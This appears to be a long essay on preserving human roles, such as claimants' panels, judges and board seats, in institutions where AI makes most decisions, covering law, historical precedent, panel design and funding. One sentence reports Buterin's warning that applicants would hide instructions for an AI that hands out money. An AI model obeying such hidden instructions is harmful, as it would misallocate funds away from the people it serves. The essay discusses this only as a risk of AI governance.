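A single owner of both companies would keep the seats, because the total would be €20 million with them and €12 million without them. A public institution without rivals is in a similar position, because it can't gain business by dropping its human seats or lose any by keeping them. A woman who disagrees with the benefits agency has to go to its appeals panel, even if a panel in another country would answer within hours. Parliament also has no competitor that can pass laws for the same people.

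Courts have rivals for some of their work. Companies can agree to settle a contract dispute by private arbitration, and in November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. A human arbitrator still reviews and issues its awards. If such services became much faster, state courts could lose commercial cases while keeping criminal trials and benefit appeals. Parliaments may also compete indirectly, since a company that finds a country's laws slow to change can invest elsewhere.

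Institutions without rivals still face pressure to replace people with machines. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases, and a government that could clear them with AI would be tempted to, whatever other countries did. But voters and ministers have more choice than a firm that is losing customers, because they can decide how much delay they will accept to keep human judges.

Armies have the least choice about whether to reserve decisions for humans. If attacking drones cover the last kilometre in 20 seconds and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can stop only one. An army that fires automatically can stop as many as it has interceptors for. Governments have been reluctant to commit themselves to requiring human approval. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of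 force", but did not require a person to approve every shot. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. A treaty could in principle bind both sides, as a law binds competing companies, but each side would need to verify that the other's weapons waited for human approval.

A court that faces no competition can keep a useless official as easily as a valuable human judge, because it won't lose cases to a competitor either way. The survival of a reserved role in such an institution is therefore no evidence that anyone needs it.

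### What the law already reserves

Among existing laws, company law comes closest to reserving a whole role for humans. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, not a company. Germany has the same rule for both the management board and the supervisory board of a stock corporation. Britain requires only that each company have at least one human director. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to stop companies from hiding behind other companies, but they also keep AI systems off the board.

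These laws control who holds a seat more than how the holder uses it. British directors must exercise independent judgment, but it would be hard to prove that a director who always followed an AI's recommendations had failed to do so. Companies can also choose where to register, and a jurisdiction could relax its rules to attract their fees. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American limited liability companies, which have more flexible rules than corporations, could already give an AI system effective control.

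Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, reserves less for humans. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The third exception matters most for a benefits agency, because Parliament could let AI decide all 100,000 claims by passing a law with adequate safeguards. In practice, Article 22 often guarantees at most a human review of a decision the machine has already made.

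The word "solely" also gives employers and agencies a reason to add a human who does nothing. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a computed credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Having a person nominally make the final choice therefore does not always avoid the rule.

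The EU AI Act reserves the oversight of high-risk systems for people. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits count as high-risk. But nobody has to approve each claim, and an agency could comply with a small team that watched for problems and stepped in when it found one. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

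Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because technical standards were late, but also as part of a programme to make European business more competitive, so even a rule that covers the whole EU market is under pressure from competitors outside it.

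California has reserved a role for humans in decisions to fire or discipline workers. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a bill that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems for these decisions. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). When an employer relies primarily, but not solely, on such a system, the bill requires a human review, notice to the worker and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). So a human has to take part in the final decision, but a machine can do most of the work leading up to it.

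The law took two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version in October 2025 because he thought its rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of the 2026 bill as a narrower version of the vetoed one. Before the final votes, Allwork.Space reported that the 2026 bill would take effect on 1 July 2027.

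The law's strength will depend on enforcement. Workers can't sue under it and have to rely on the state labor commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors. In the example of the two companies, the expected fine had to exceed what each gained by breaking the rule. If officials investigate few dismissals, a large employer might reasonably treat the occasional penalty as a business cost.

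The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft on 3 June, would go further and reserve the final decision in every case for a human judge. AI could advise, but no judgment or finding could rest on its output alone. An official who made a harmful mistake with AI's help could not escape responsibility by blaming a fabricated citation or a system that nobody could understand. The draft would also ban using AI to score people's risk of fleeing or reoffending, even to advise a judge on bail, and no authority could relax that ban.

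The same draft encourages courts to adopt AI wherever it would reduce delays, and requires officials to give written reasons for refusing a system. Officials must generally take reasonable care to check AI's output, but the official responsible can skip the check if he records why. A busy judge could therefore keep the exclusive right to decide while doing less and less of the work. The draft would not automatically bind any court. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) explains that the Chief Justice of India would choose when it applied to the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would choose for the courts below.

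Apart from the company laws, these measures mostly reserve a step in a decision for people and leave the rest of the job open to machines. This makes them easier for businesses to accept, but institutions can also obey them with very few people. Where those people check decisions routinely, the evidence on whether their review achieves anything is discouraging.

### How much work needs a human by rule

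Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, study how AI affects employment in different occupations. In rating how well AI could do each task, they use the category "institutional authority" for work that people accept as valid only if a human does it. Sometimes the law requires a human, as when a judge issues a ruling or an engineer stamps a building plan. In other cases people expect one, as when a priest conducts a ceremony or a chief executive presents the company's results.

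They put an elected official casting a vote in the second group. This understates the legal protection that many legislators have. The US Constitution, for example, requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 and to have been a citizen for seven years. Constitutional requirements like these rule out an AI system more firmly than public expectation does, and they are much harder to change than habits.

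Dominski and Lee's figures give only a rough idea of how much work is reserved. In a 2026 revision, they had a language model divide 19,281 tasks from a US occupational database into smaller steps. Decision and judgment, where the act of deciding is itself the product, took up 6.1% of task time. But much of that work isn't reserved. American law doesn't generally require a human to approve a loan, for example. Some reserved work also falls outside this category, such as giving advice or certifying accounts. Nor is the figure a share of all working hours, because it doesn't account for how many people do each task.

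One of their examples shows how small a reserved step can be. The language model split the preparation of a tax return into six steps and classified four of them, which take up 80% of the time, as work AI agents could complete. Talking to the client took another 12%, and authorising the return took 8%. If an accountant now spends an hour on a return, a rule that only a human may authorise it would protect about five minutes of her work.

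Dominski and Lee also asked three language models to rate AI's potential with and without the practical obstacles to using it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average task scored 55.4 for what AI agents could technically do, but 43.6 once the models allowed for cost, regulation and the state of employers' computer systems. By the models' estimates, these obstacles together matter quite a lot, but the figures don't separate the effect of law from the rest. The researchers told the models to assume that present institutions stay as they are. If legislatures repealed the rules, the human advantage that depends on them would disappear without any improvement in AI.

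### Ministers and directors in name

Some governments and companies have instead given AI systems titles that humans used to hold. The best-known case is Diella, which began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on Albania's website for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister for public procurement and promised that government tenders would become free of corruption.

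Rama kept the legal power, because the president's decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Albania's constitution doesn't provide for a minister who isn't a person. The opposition still challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court. In December 2025 a court put the head and deputy head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the officials and not Diella's decisions, but it illustrates that the people a machine depends on can be bribed even if the machine can't.

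Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. This went further than Albania's announcement, because a vote can change a decision. But Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, so it is doubtful whether SKAI's vote would count if contested. The other directors can also outvote SKAI, and the government, as the fund's only shareholder, can remove it.

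In February 2024, International Holding Company, a large conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as an observer at board meetings. It analyses data for the directors but has no vote, so the human directors kept all their legal power.

None of the three appointments let an AI system overrule the people who had appointed it. But they do suggest that leaders see some advantage in appearing to share power with a machine, whether to look modern or to distance themselves from unpopular decisions. A system may also have more influence than its legal position implies. If Samruk-Kazyna's directors usually followed SKAI's advice, SKAI would largely determine the board's decisions whether or not its own vote was valid.

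### Locomotive firemen and petrol attendants

In some older cases, rules preserved jobs that machines had made largely unnecessary. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire that drove the engine. Diesel engines had no such fire, but in 1937 American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of their diesels. The union argued that he could help watch the track and take over if the driver fell ill. The railways replied that, at least on freight trains, another crew member could usually do this.

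By the early 1960s, the railways claimed that unnecessary firemen were costing them around $200 million a year. The agreement covered nearly all the big railways, so it gave none of them an advantage over the others. But it didn't cover lorries, and the railways' share of freight between cities had fallen from about two thirds just after the Second World War to less than half. Firemen's wages were only a minor cause of that decline among many, but they made the railways keener to fight.

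The dispute nearly caused a national strike in 1963. Congress sent it to compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed railways to abolish about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards, but let long-serving firemen stay until they retired or left. Roughly 18,000 jobs disappeared in two years. The award then expired and the argument resumed, until a 1972 agreement let the remaining jobs disappear gradually as their holders moved on. The reservation had lasted 35 years, and the settlement that ended it spared most of the people who had built careers on it.

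Petrol attendants have lasted longer. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own cars in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both officially for safety. Self-service proved safe enough in other states over the following decades, but the bans stayed. Economists have estimated that they add a few cents to the price of a gallon. At four cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays an extra $20, which is too little for most people to campaign about. Most New Jersey residents also like the service, with 73% saying in a 2022 Rutgers University poll that they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

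Competition did little to weaken the bans on self-service gasoline in Oregon and New Jersey, because every station in the state had to employ attendants and few drivers will cross a state border to fill up. Oregon relaxed its ban in rural areas before allowing self-service statewide in August 2023, after 72 years. Stations in its more populous counties may still make only half of their pumps self-service, and they may not charge extra at the attended ones. New Jersey still has its ban.

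These histories fit the example of the two companies fairly well. A rule lasts if it binds everyone who could take the business, and it is harder to keep when a competitor escapes it. On this evidence, an appeals panel that costs each taxpayer a few cents a year could last for generations, since it has no rivals and few people would notice the expense.

But a fireman with nothing to do cost a railway only his wages. A representative who does her job properly will sometimes block the institution's plans, so her cost rises the more she uses her power. If the agency's board refuses to demand an extra document from claimants, the minister loses the saving he hoped for on top of the €1.1 million the board costs. He has much less reason to abolish a board that agrees to everything. The pressure on reserved seats may therefore remove the useful ones first and leave those whose holders, like the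 fireman, have no effect.

The jobs also had different defenders. Firemen could stop the trains, which is why Congress had to step in, and petrol station owners lobbied to keep the ban. Claimants can't strike, and unions will be less able to help them if institutions come to need workers less. Representatives may have a better argument than the firemen did, because claimants still need someone to speak for them after the agency buys a better machine. But the firemen kept their jobs for decades on a weak argument with the backing of a strong union, and a human board may lack that backing.

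## How the roles could be designed

If legislators want a human panel to do more than firemen did on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, they have to settle what the panel decides, who sits on it, what it can do when it disagrees with the machine, what help it gets and how long its members stay. These choices depend on one another. For example, a veto is easier to defend if voters can remove the people who hold it, and a panel that meets for one weekend can do little with a thousand pages of records.

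### Rules, appeals or single claims

If a few people set the agency's goals and rules, their decisions affect all 100,000 claimants, often on questions where no machine has a more accurate answer. But their mistakes also affect every claimant, and these people depend on the AI's forecasts of what each rule would do.

People who hear appeals affect fewer lives, but they can answer to a claimant in person. However, appeals come only from people who complain. A man too ill to read his refusal letter won't appeal, so an appeals panel may never see the worst mistakes. The panel could partly make up for this by also examining a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

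Judging by the agency's figures, ordinary claims are the worst place to put people. Deciding a few would teach them how the rules work, but they could learn much of this by practicing on last year's closed cases with the AI's answers hidden, where their mistakes wouldn't harm claimants.

The people who write the rules should not also hear the appeals, since someone who voted for a deadline will be slow to find it unfair. But the appeals panel should be able to send a rule back to the board with a list of the people it has hurt.

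### Elected, appointed, nominated or drawn by lot

Voters can remove an elected member, which no other method allows. But few people would vote in an election for the board of a benefits agency. When England and Wales first elected police and crime commissioners in 2012, turnout was only about 15%, and a small organised group can win an election with such low turnout.

A minister who appoints members can look for skills, such as experience of disability law, but he can also pick people who agree with him and decline to reappoint anyone who has made trouble.

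The people affected can choose their own representatives, as German employees do when they elect worker directors. A member nominated by a union or a claimants' association has an organisation to brief and defend her, but she also has an interest in the outcome. A board made up only of claimants, for example, would benefit from raising payments that taxpayers fund.

Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by sortition, or drawing lots, and many countries still choose jurors this way. People chosen by lot owe their seats to nobody, need no campaign money, and resemble the public more closely than politicians do. In Pitkin's terms, sortition is strong on resemblance but weak on accountability, because nobody chose the members and they don't face re-election. Many will also know nothing about the subject when they start.

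### How the lottery works

*Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, compared eight lasting schemes in Belgium, France, Germany, Austria and the European Union. All eight hold the lottery in two stages. Organisers first invite people at random, usually from a population register. They then use stratified selection to choose a group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and place of residence.

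Stratification matters most for small panels. If 40% of claimants have a chronic illness, a representative panel of 11 would have four or five chronically ill members, but a simple lottery would select two or fewer about 12% of the time. Reserving four seats for chronically ill claimants and filling them by a separate draw prevents this.

Stratification does much less to correct for people who refuse. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, about 10% of those invited accept, according to OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, which considers that rate high. If half of claimants trust the agency and 15% of them accept an invitation, but only 5% of the other half do, the overall rate is 10%, yet three quarters of the volunteers trust the agency. Balancing the volunteers by age and sex would barely reduce that bias. Organisers can also ask about trust and balance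 for it, but they can only do this for attitudes they think to ask about.

The list used for the lottery also affects who can be chosen. Paris drew its first permanent assembly from the electoral roll, which left out many foreign residents. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* reports that since 2023 the 100 seats have gone to 80 people from the roll, 15 residents from outside the EU and five people aged 16 or 17. Someone also needs to watch the organisers. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly lost seven replacement members after it emerged that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

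### How large a panel should be

Suppose 60% of the public prefers faster decisions to higher payments, and that panel members vote as they would have done at home. The chance that a random panel of 11 has a majority for faster decisions is the chance of drawing at least six people who want them:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11.

C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. The sum is about 75%, so about one such panel in four would vote against the public's wishes by chance. The table adds two larger panels, a question on which the public is more evenly divided, and the speaking time each member would get in a six-hour day.

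| Members | Majority matches the public's, if 60% agree | If 55% agree | Speaking time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 63% | 33 minutes |
| 27 | 86% | 70% | 13 minutes |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | Under 4 minutes |

The panel of 101 reports opinion far better than a panel of 11, but it costs about nine times as much, and its members can barely have a conversation. Large assemblies usually split into small tables, so each person gets more time to speak but hears only a fraction of the discussion. El Herfi and colleagues found regional assemblies of 25 to 60 people and national or European ones of around 150. They also cite research in which the public saw larger assemblies as more legitimate.

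If the only purpose were to report opinion, an ordinary poll would work better than any of these panels. Digital twins would be cheaper still, but adding more of them doesn't remove the errors they share. A panel is worth more than a poll because its members learn and change their minds. Once they do, the figures in the table no longer measure how well the panel works. A small panel for discussion, backed by a larger body for close or important votes, would avoid much of the conflict.

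### What powers to give it

The right to set the agenda is among the mildest powers a representative role could have. Ostbelgien's parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people in 2019. The council picks subjects, and a separate panel drawn by lot studies each one and makes recommendations. The recommendations aren't binding, but the parliament must debate them twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). Politicians must justify any refusal. Anna Stuers, the scheme's secretary, says in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* that the parliament's committees explained their refusals in detail.

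The scheme held six of these panels in its first five years, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Carnegie UK credits them with a ban on smartphones in schools, easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living homes, and money to attract young people into nursing. Many governments restricted phones in schools in those years without asking a citizens' panel, so Ostbelgien might have banned them anyway. The board seats for relatives are better evidence of the panels' influence, because politicians seem less likely to have thought of those unprompted.

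Paris lets its citizens' assembly draft a municipal law. In 2023–24 a working group spent eight months on homelessness and held around 30 hearings. DemNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes how members then asked officials which proposals were possible and how soon, and reduced 43 recommendations to 20. The whole assembly approved the text unanimously, and the city council adopted it in July 2024. Chwalisz's *From Recommendations to Implementation* calls this the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. In 2025 the council adopted another bill, with 20 measures on participation in the city's decisions.

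This is an impressive record, though much of the evidence for it comes from the city and from organisations that campaign for more public participation. Working with officials probably explains part of the success, because by the time the council voted, the bill contained little that the city couldn't carry out. A proposal that the council strongly opposed would test the limits of an assembly's powers.

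Members of France's national climate convention learned what happened to their proposals. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". When the convention delivered 149 of them, he immediately rejected three, and the government weakened or dropped many others. The 150 members met again in 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

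Ireland refers the biggest questions to all voters. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Neither body could call a referendum itself, and calling one doesn't guarantee approval. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments that came from a later assembly on gender equality, after the government had changed some of the wording.

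A panel can also have a direct say in the decision, through a vote, a veto or a power of delay. A single vote on a larger board rarely changes the outcome, while a veto lets a few people who may be wrong block everyone else indefinitely. Delay is a compromise that Britain adopted for the House of Lords, which since 1949 has been able to hold up most bills for about a year.

Suppose the agency's board proposes a rule that would save €4 million a year. If the panel objects without good reason, a three-month delay costs €1 million, while a veto costs €4 million every year until somebody lifts it. If the objection is sound, three months is long enough for Parliament and the newspapers to hear about it. But delay works only if somebody outside the panel cares enough to act. If institutions stop needing people, fewer people will be able to act, and the case for a veto becomes stronger.

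### Groups that outlast a panel

Some political scientists think that enthusiasts for sortition and deliberation overlook most of what makes democracy work. In their view, politics is mainly a contest between organised groups with conflicting interests, and the losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. People usually form their opinions as members of a family, a church, a union or a party. These groups also teach them to bargain and to stick together after a setback. An assembly whose members serve for only six months does none of these things.

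One example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of the coalition's members were furious and others were pleased. The coalition could have split, but its leaders, who had met regularly for years to work through their differences, kept it together. The next year it helped win a large package of social laws, although the party that passed them had a majority of one in the state senate.

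Disagreements can also turn strangers into a lasting public. The United States took about ten years to agree on a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families. Few of those involved got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result.

The criticism is strongest on power. Firemen could stop the trains, but 27 people picked by lot can't stop anything once the law that created their panel is gone. It is weaker as an argument for leaving representation to organised groups, because people who claim benefits for four months between jobs, or who are too depressed to attend meetings, rarely form associations, and a lottery can reach at least some of them. A panel can include both kinds of member. El Herfi and colleagues cite evidence that the public prefers mixed bodies of politicians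 and citizens to purely random ones, though that research didn't cover unions or associations.

### Advice, records and time

A panel that gets all its information from the agency's AI will mostly see what the agency sees. The panel could have its own AI adviser, from a different supplier, instructed to look for the strongest objections to each proposal. This would help less if both systems were built on the same model, because they would tend to miss the same things. Parliament should also choose and pay for the adviser, so that a minister can't replace it with a more agreeable one.

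At an assembly in Seoul, fifty randomly chosen residents of one district discussed climate policy while an AI system sorted comments from other citizens and showed which views many people shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the project in its account of a July 2026 workshop, where participants generally thought AI was most useful for supporting human decisions. Some warned that an AI moderator has power over the result, since it chooses what to ask, what to remember and how to report what people said. Assembly members therefore need access to the original comments, and staff to check the summaries against the originals.

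Representatives need the same access to records as the agency has, including individual files and the options the AI considered and rejected. Otherwise the agency chooses what they see.

Giving members enough time is harder. Citizens' councils in the Austrian region of Vorarlberg usually meet for a day and a half, while French conventions last six to nine months. El Herfi and colleagues think longer processes produce sounder recommendations but tire people out. Those who drop out are likely to be people with inflexible jobs or children to look after, so a longer process can leave a group less representative than the one the lottery selected.

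### Terms and removal

Members of Ostbelgien's council serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. OIDP says one aim was to avoid long terms like those in parliament. A member who will leave soon has no career to protect, but she may leave just as she starts to understand the agency. If members change often, influence will tend to pass to the staff and the AI, because they stay and have the record of what happened before. With very long terms, members get to know the managers well and may become reluctant to embarrass them. Replacing a third at a time means that some members always know the work.

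A court, or a large majority of the other members, should be able to remove members who take bribes or never turn up. The minister whose plans the members examine should never have that power.

The panel as a whole needs similar protection. Germany's federal citizens' councils have no permanent legal basis, so parliament has to approve each one. A government minister led the creation of Brussels's permanent climate assembly, and El Herfi and colleagues say the 2024 elections left its future uncertain. Ostbelgien's council is based on a parliamentary decree, and they consider it the most firmly established of the eight schemes.

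### Machines as the engine, people at the wheel

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a different design, in which AI does nearly all the work and a human mechanism supplies a small amount of high-quality judgment. He doesn't want to put one AI system in charge. In September 2025 he warned that if an AI handed out money, applicants would hide instructions to it wherever they could (ForkLog, *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*).

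*Distilled Human Judgment* explains the method with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to mark but time for only 100. Several AI systems mark all 1,000 without being told which 100 the teacher will mark, so each has to mark every assignment carefully. The teacher then marks her 100, and the system whose marks are closest to hers sets the marks for the other 900.

A project called Deep Funding has used human jurors and AI models to allocate donations to the free software that Ethereum depends on. Jurors compare two programs at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. Competing AI models propose how to divide the money among thousands of programs, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine the shares.

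A benefits agency could use the method to choose between AI systems. A panel would decide a few hundred cases, and the system that agreed with it most often would decide the other claims that year. A minister would then find it harder to install an AI that quietly refused more people, because that AI would agree with the panel less often.

The trials have exposed several weaknesses, however, and one is that jurors often disagree. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. Two jurors picked the same program 89% of the time when the programs were very different, but only 63% of the time when they were similar. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Jurors who thought for longer did not clearly do better. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez found that 78.5% of the pairs in one dataset had been judged by just one juror each, so nobody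 could tell whether other jurors would have agreed.

Jurors also overstated the differences between programs by a factor of about three, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of a later version. One juror rated a program 999 times as valuable as another, which helped the first program get about a quarter of all the money. Only about 20 people completed the later version's questions, and the developer concluded that the main obstacle was motivation.

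That version also showed jurors an AI's summary of each program and its suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, which made them more confident. But if jurors tend to follow the suggestions, they are partly judging the competing models by how well they match another AI.

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta accept that a small jury's answers are noisy and may be biased. They propose a market in which traders bet on what jurors would say and anyone can pay to have a jury check a result. The market could average out some of the noise but, as they acknowledge, traders who knew about the jurors' bias would build it into their prices. A software company could also afford to pay for a check more easily than a claimant with no income.

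Two further problems matter more at an agency. First, a small sample can miss rare harm. If a flaw affects one claim in 1,000 and hurts 100 people a year, a random check of 200 claims has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Second, jurors can answer only the questions someone gives them. A juror who compares two cases under a deadline rule cannot say that the rule should be dropped. Buterin's method is therefore promising for supervising decisions in single cases but poor for choosing goals.

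### A panel for the benefits agency

The agency could rebuild its claimants' panel, which so far only reports to the board, into a body with some power of its own. The panel would have 27 members. A stratified lottery among people who had claimed in the past three years would select 18, and unions, disability organisations and claimants' associations would nominate the other nine. Members would serve for 18 months, with six lottery members and three nominated members replaced every six months. The appeals panel would stay separate.

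The board would have to send the panel every proposed change to the rules. Panel members would write down their view before they saw any advice from an AI, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to follow it. A majority could delay the change for three months, and the agency would have to publish their objections. If the board still wanted the change, the panel could refer it to a weekend assembly of 101 people drawn from the whole adult population, since taxpayers have a stake too. Parliament would then have to vote on the rule. The panel could also put four items a year on the board's agenda, and the board would have to vote on each and give its reasons.

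Members would meet for two days a month. They would have paid leave from work, a small staff, their own AI adviser and the right to see any record, with names removed. They would also split into nine groups of three to decide 198 closed cases a year without seeing the AI's answers. If a group disagreed with the AI, the board would have to consider whether the AI had misapplied the rule or the rule itself was at fault.

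An auditor who reported to Parliament would test every year whether the panel had changed anything. The board would file each proposal with the auditor before the panel saw it. The agency would then run the previous year's 100,000 claims through both the original rule and the final one, which software can do easily, and count the decisions that differed. A change due to the panel would count only if it altered at least 100 decisions, so members couldn't pass the test with trivial wording changes. For rules that work by making people give up, such as a demand for another document, the auditor would have to estimate the effect separately. The count would measure the panel's influence, and Parliament would have to judge whether the changes were good.

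A count of zero could also mean that the board had behaved well because it expected objections. To check for this, the auditor would slip ten drafts with a serious fault into the year's work and withdraw each one after the panel had voted. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. To pass, the panel would have to stop at least five of the faulty drafts and let most sound proposals through. An alert panel that caught each fault 70% of the time would stop five or more in 95% of years, while a panel that hardly read the drafts and caught each fault 20% of the time would do so in 3%.

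If the panel changed nothing for two years running, the law that created it would expire six months later unless Parliament voted to renew it. Before voting, Parliament would see whether the panel had caught the faults in the planted drafts. If it had, it might deserve stronger powers or another chance, but if it had missed them, it would be hard to defend. A year would not count if the agency had withheld records or cut the panel's staff, since a minister could otherwise get rid of the panel by making it fail. If the panel closed, its budget would go to independent checks of the AI.

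## How the roles could be paid for

The redesigned claimants' panel at the benefits agency would need funding every year. If its 27 members each receive €200 a day for 24 days, their pay would come to about €130,000. If staff, the AI adviser and record handling cost another €270,000, the total would be about €400,000 a year, or €4 a claim. Whoever pays this may be able to influence what the members say.

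### Why the market would not pay

An employer who cared only about output would pay a panel member almost nothing, because the AI decides a claim for €1 and could probably draft objections to a new rule for little more.

The panel's main benefit also goes to people who haven't paid for it. Suppose it stops a rule that would have cost each of the 100,000 claimants €20 on average. Together they save €2 million, five times what the panel costs. But if the panel asked each claimant for a voluntary €4, one who refused would keep her €4 and still save her €20, provided enough others paid. If most claimants reason this way, there will be no panel, although nearly all of them would have been better off with one. American public-sector unions face this problem. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, they can't charge workers who decline to join, but they generally still have to bargain for them.

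Similarly, Korinek and Juelfs point out that a firm may profit from automating a job that produces an important public good, because the loss falls on society rather than the firm. An agency has even less reason to pay voluntarily for people whose job is to object to its plans.

### General taxation

Taxpayers fund most representatives today, and hardly notice. Britain's 650 MPs had a basic salary of £93,904 in 2025–26, or £61 million in all, which is less than £1 per resident. The 535 voting members of the US Congress earn $174,000 each, or about 27 cents per American. (Staff, offices and pensions cost much more.)

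No single taxpayer can pressure an MP by threatening to stop paying, but the government can because it writes the budget. Some countries have therefore limited politicians' control over legislators' pay. An independent body has set British MPs' pay since 2011, and the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Private funding can be worse. British MPs had no salary until 1911, so those without private wealth needed a sponsor, and trade unions supported many of the early Labour members.

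Low pay also affects who can serve. US federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, or $6.25 an hour for an eight-hour day, which is less than the federal minimum wage. An employee who still receives her wages can afford to serve on a three-week trial much more easily than a self-employed cleaner can.

General taxation has been a steady source of funding, but it relies on wages. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. The magazine calculated that if labour's share of national income fell by ten percentage points, Italy's budget deficit could more than double as a share of GDP. Representatives cost so little that governments could still afford them. But a finance minister short of money will look for cuts that few people will protest, and a claimants'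 panel would be an easy one.

### A levy on the institution

The state could instead charge the institution that the representative deals with. In Ohio, utility companies pay for the Consumers' Counsel, a public office that argues for households when the companies want to raise prices. The companies can pass the cost on in their bills, so households ultimately pay for their own advocate. The companies can't withhold the money, and it is steady because people always need electricity. But the legislature sets the office's budget, and in 2011 it cut it by about a third, to roughly $5.6 million a year. A utility that dislikes the advocate can lobby legislators for such cuts.

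German employers pay the costs of their works councils, which represent employees. A company with 200 or more employees must release at least one council member from normal work on full pay. The law protects these members from dismissal, but an employer can still corrupt a representative by paying too much. In 2007 a German court convicted Volkswagen's former personnel chief, Peter Hartz, over secret bonuses of nearly €2 million to the head of the company's works council.

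The benefits agency saves €9.9 million a year by letting the AI decide claims, so a levy of 4% of that saving would pay for the panel. If the agency's budget is fixed, claimants bear the cost through lower benefits. The law should also fix the amount of the levy, because a panel that had to negotiate its budget with the agency every year would soon learn to avoid objections that put its funding at risk.

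### A tax on AI or capital

A tax on AI companies would fall on their owners and, through higher prices, on their customers. It should raise more revenue as machines replace workers and taxes on wages bring in less. Korinek and Juelfs recommend taxing factors that gain from technology at labour's expense, because such gains are often unexpected and taxing them does little to discourage production. They also favour taxes on land, whose supply is fixed, and on pollution and congestion.

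AI profits may not be a steady source of funding, however. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) describes a model by the research institute RAND in which 10% of jobs disappear. In the most extreme case, competition forces companies to sell AI at cost and the displaced workers find no new jobs. Revenue from business taxes then falls from 2.8% of GDP today to 0.7%. Cheap AI would benefit customers but leave little profit to tax. A fixed charge per token would bring in steadier revenue if prices fell, as long as people kept using more AI.

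A few large AI companies would pay most of the tax, and they could threaten to move abroad or spend money on elections. They would have little influence over any particular panel if the tax went into the general budget. If the law reserved the tax for representatives, the representatives' budget would shrink whenever AI companies did badly, giving them a reason to treat those companies leniently.

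### An endowed fund

An endowment would free the panel from having to raise money each year. If the panel could safely spend 3% of the fund annually, about €13 million would support it indefinitely. Its funders would pay once, at the start.

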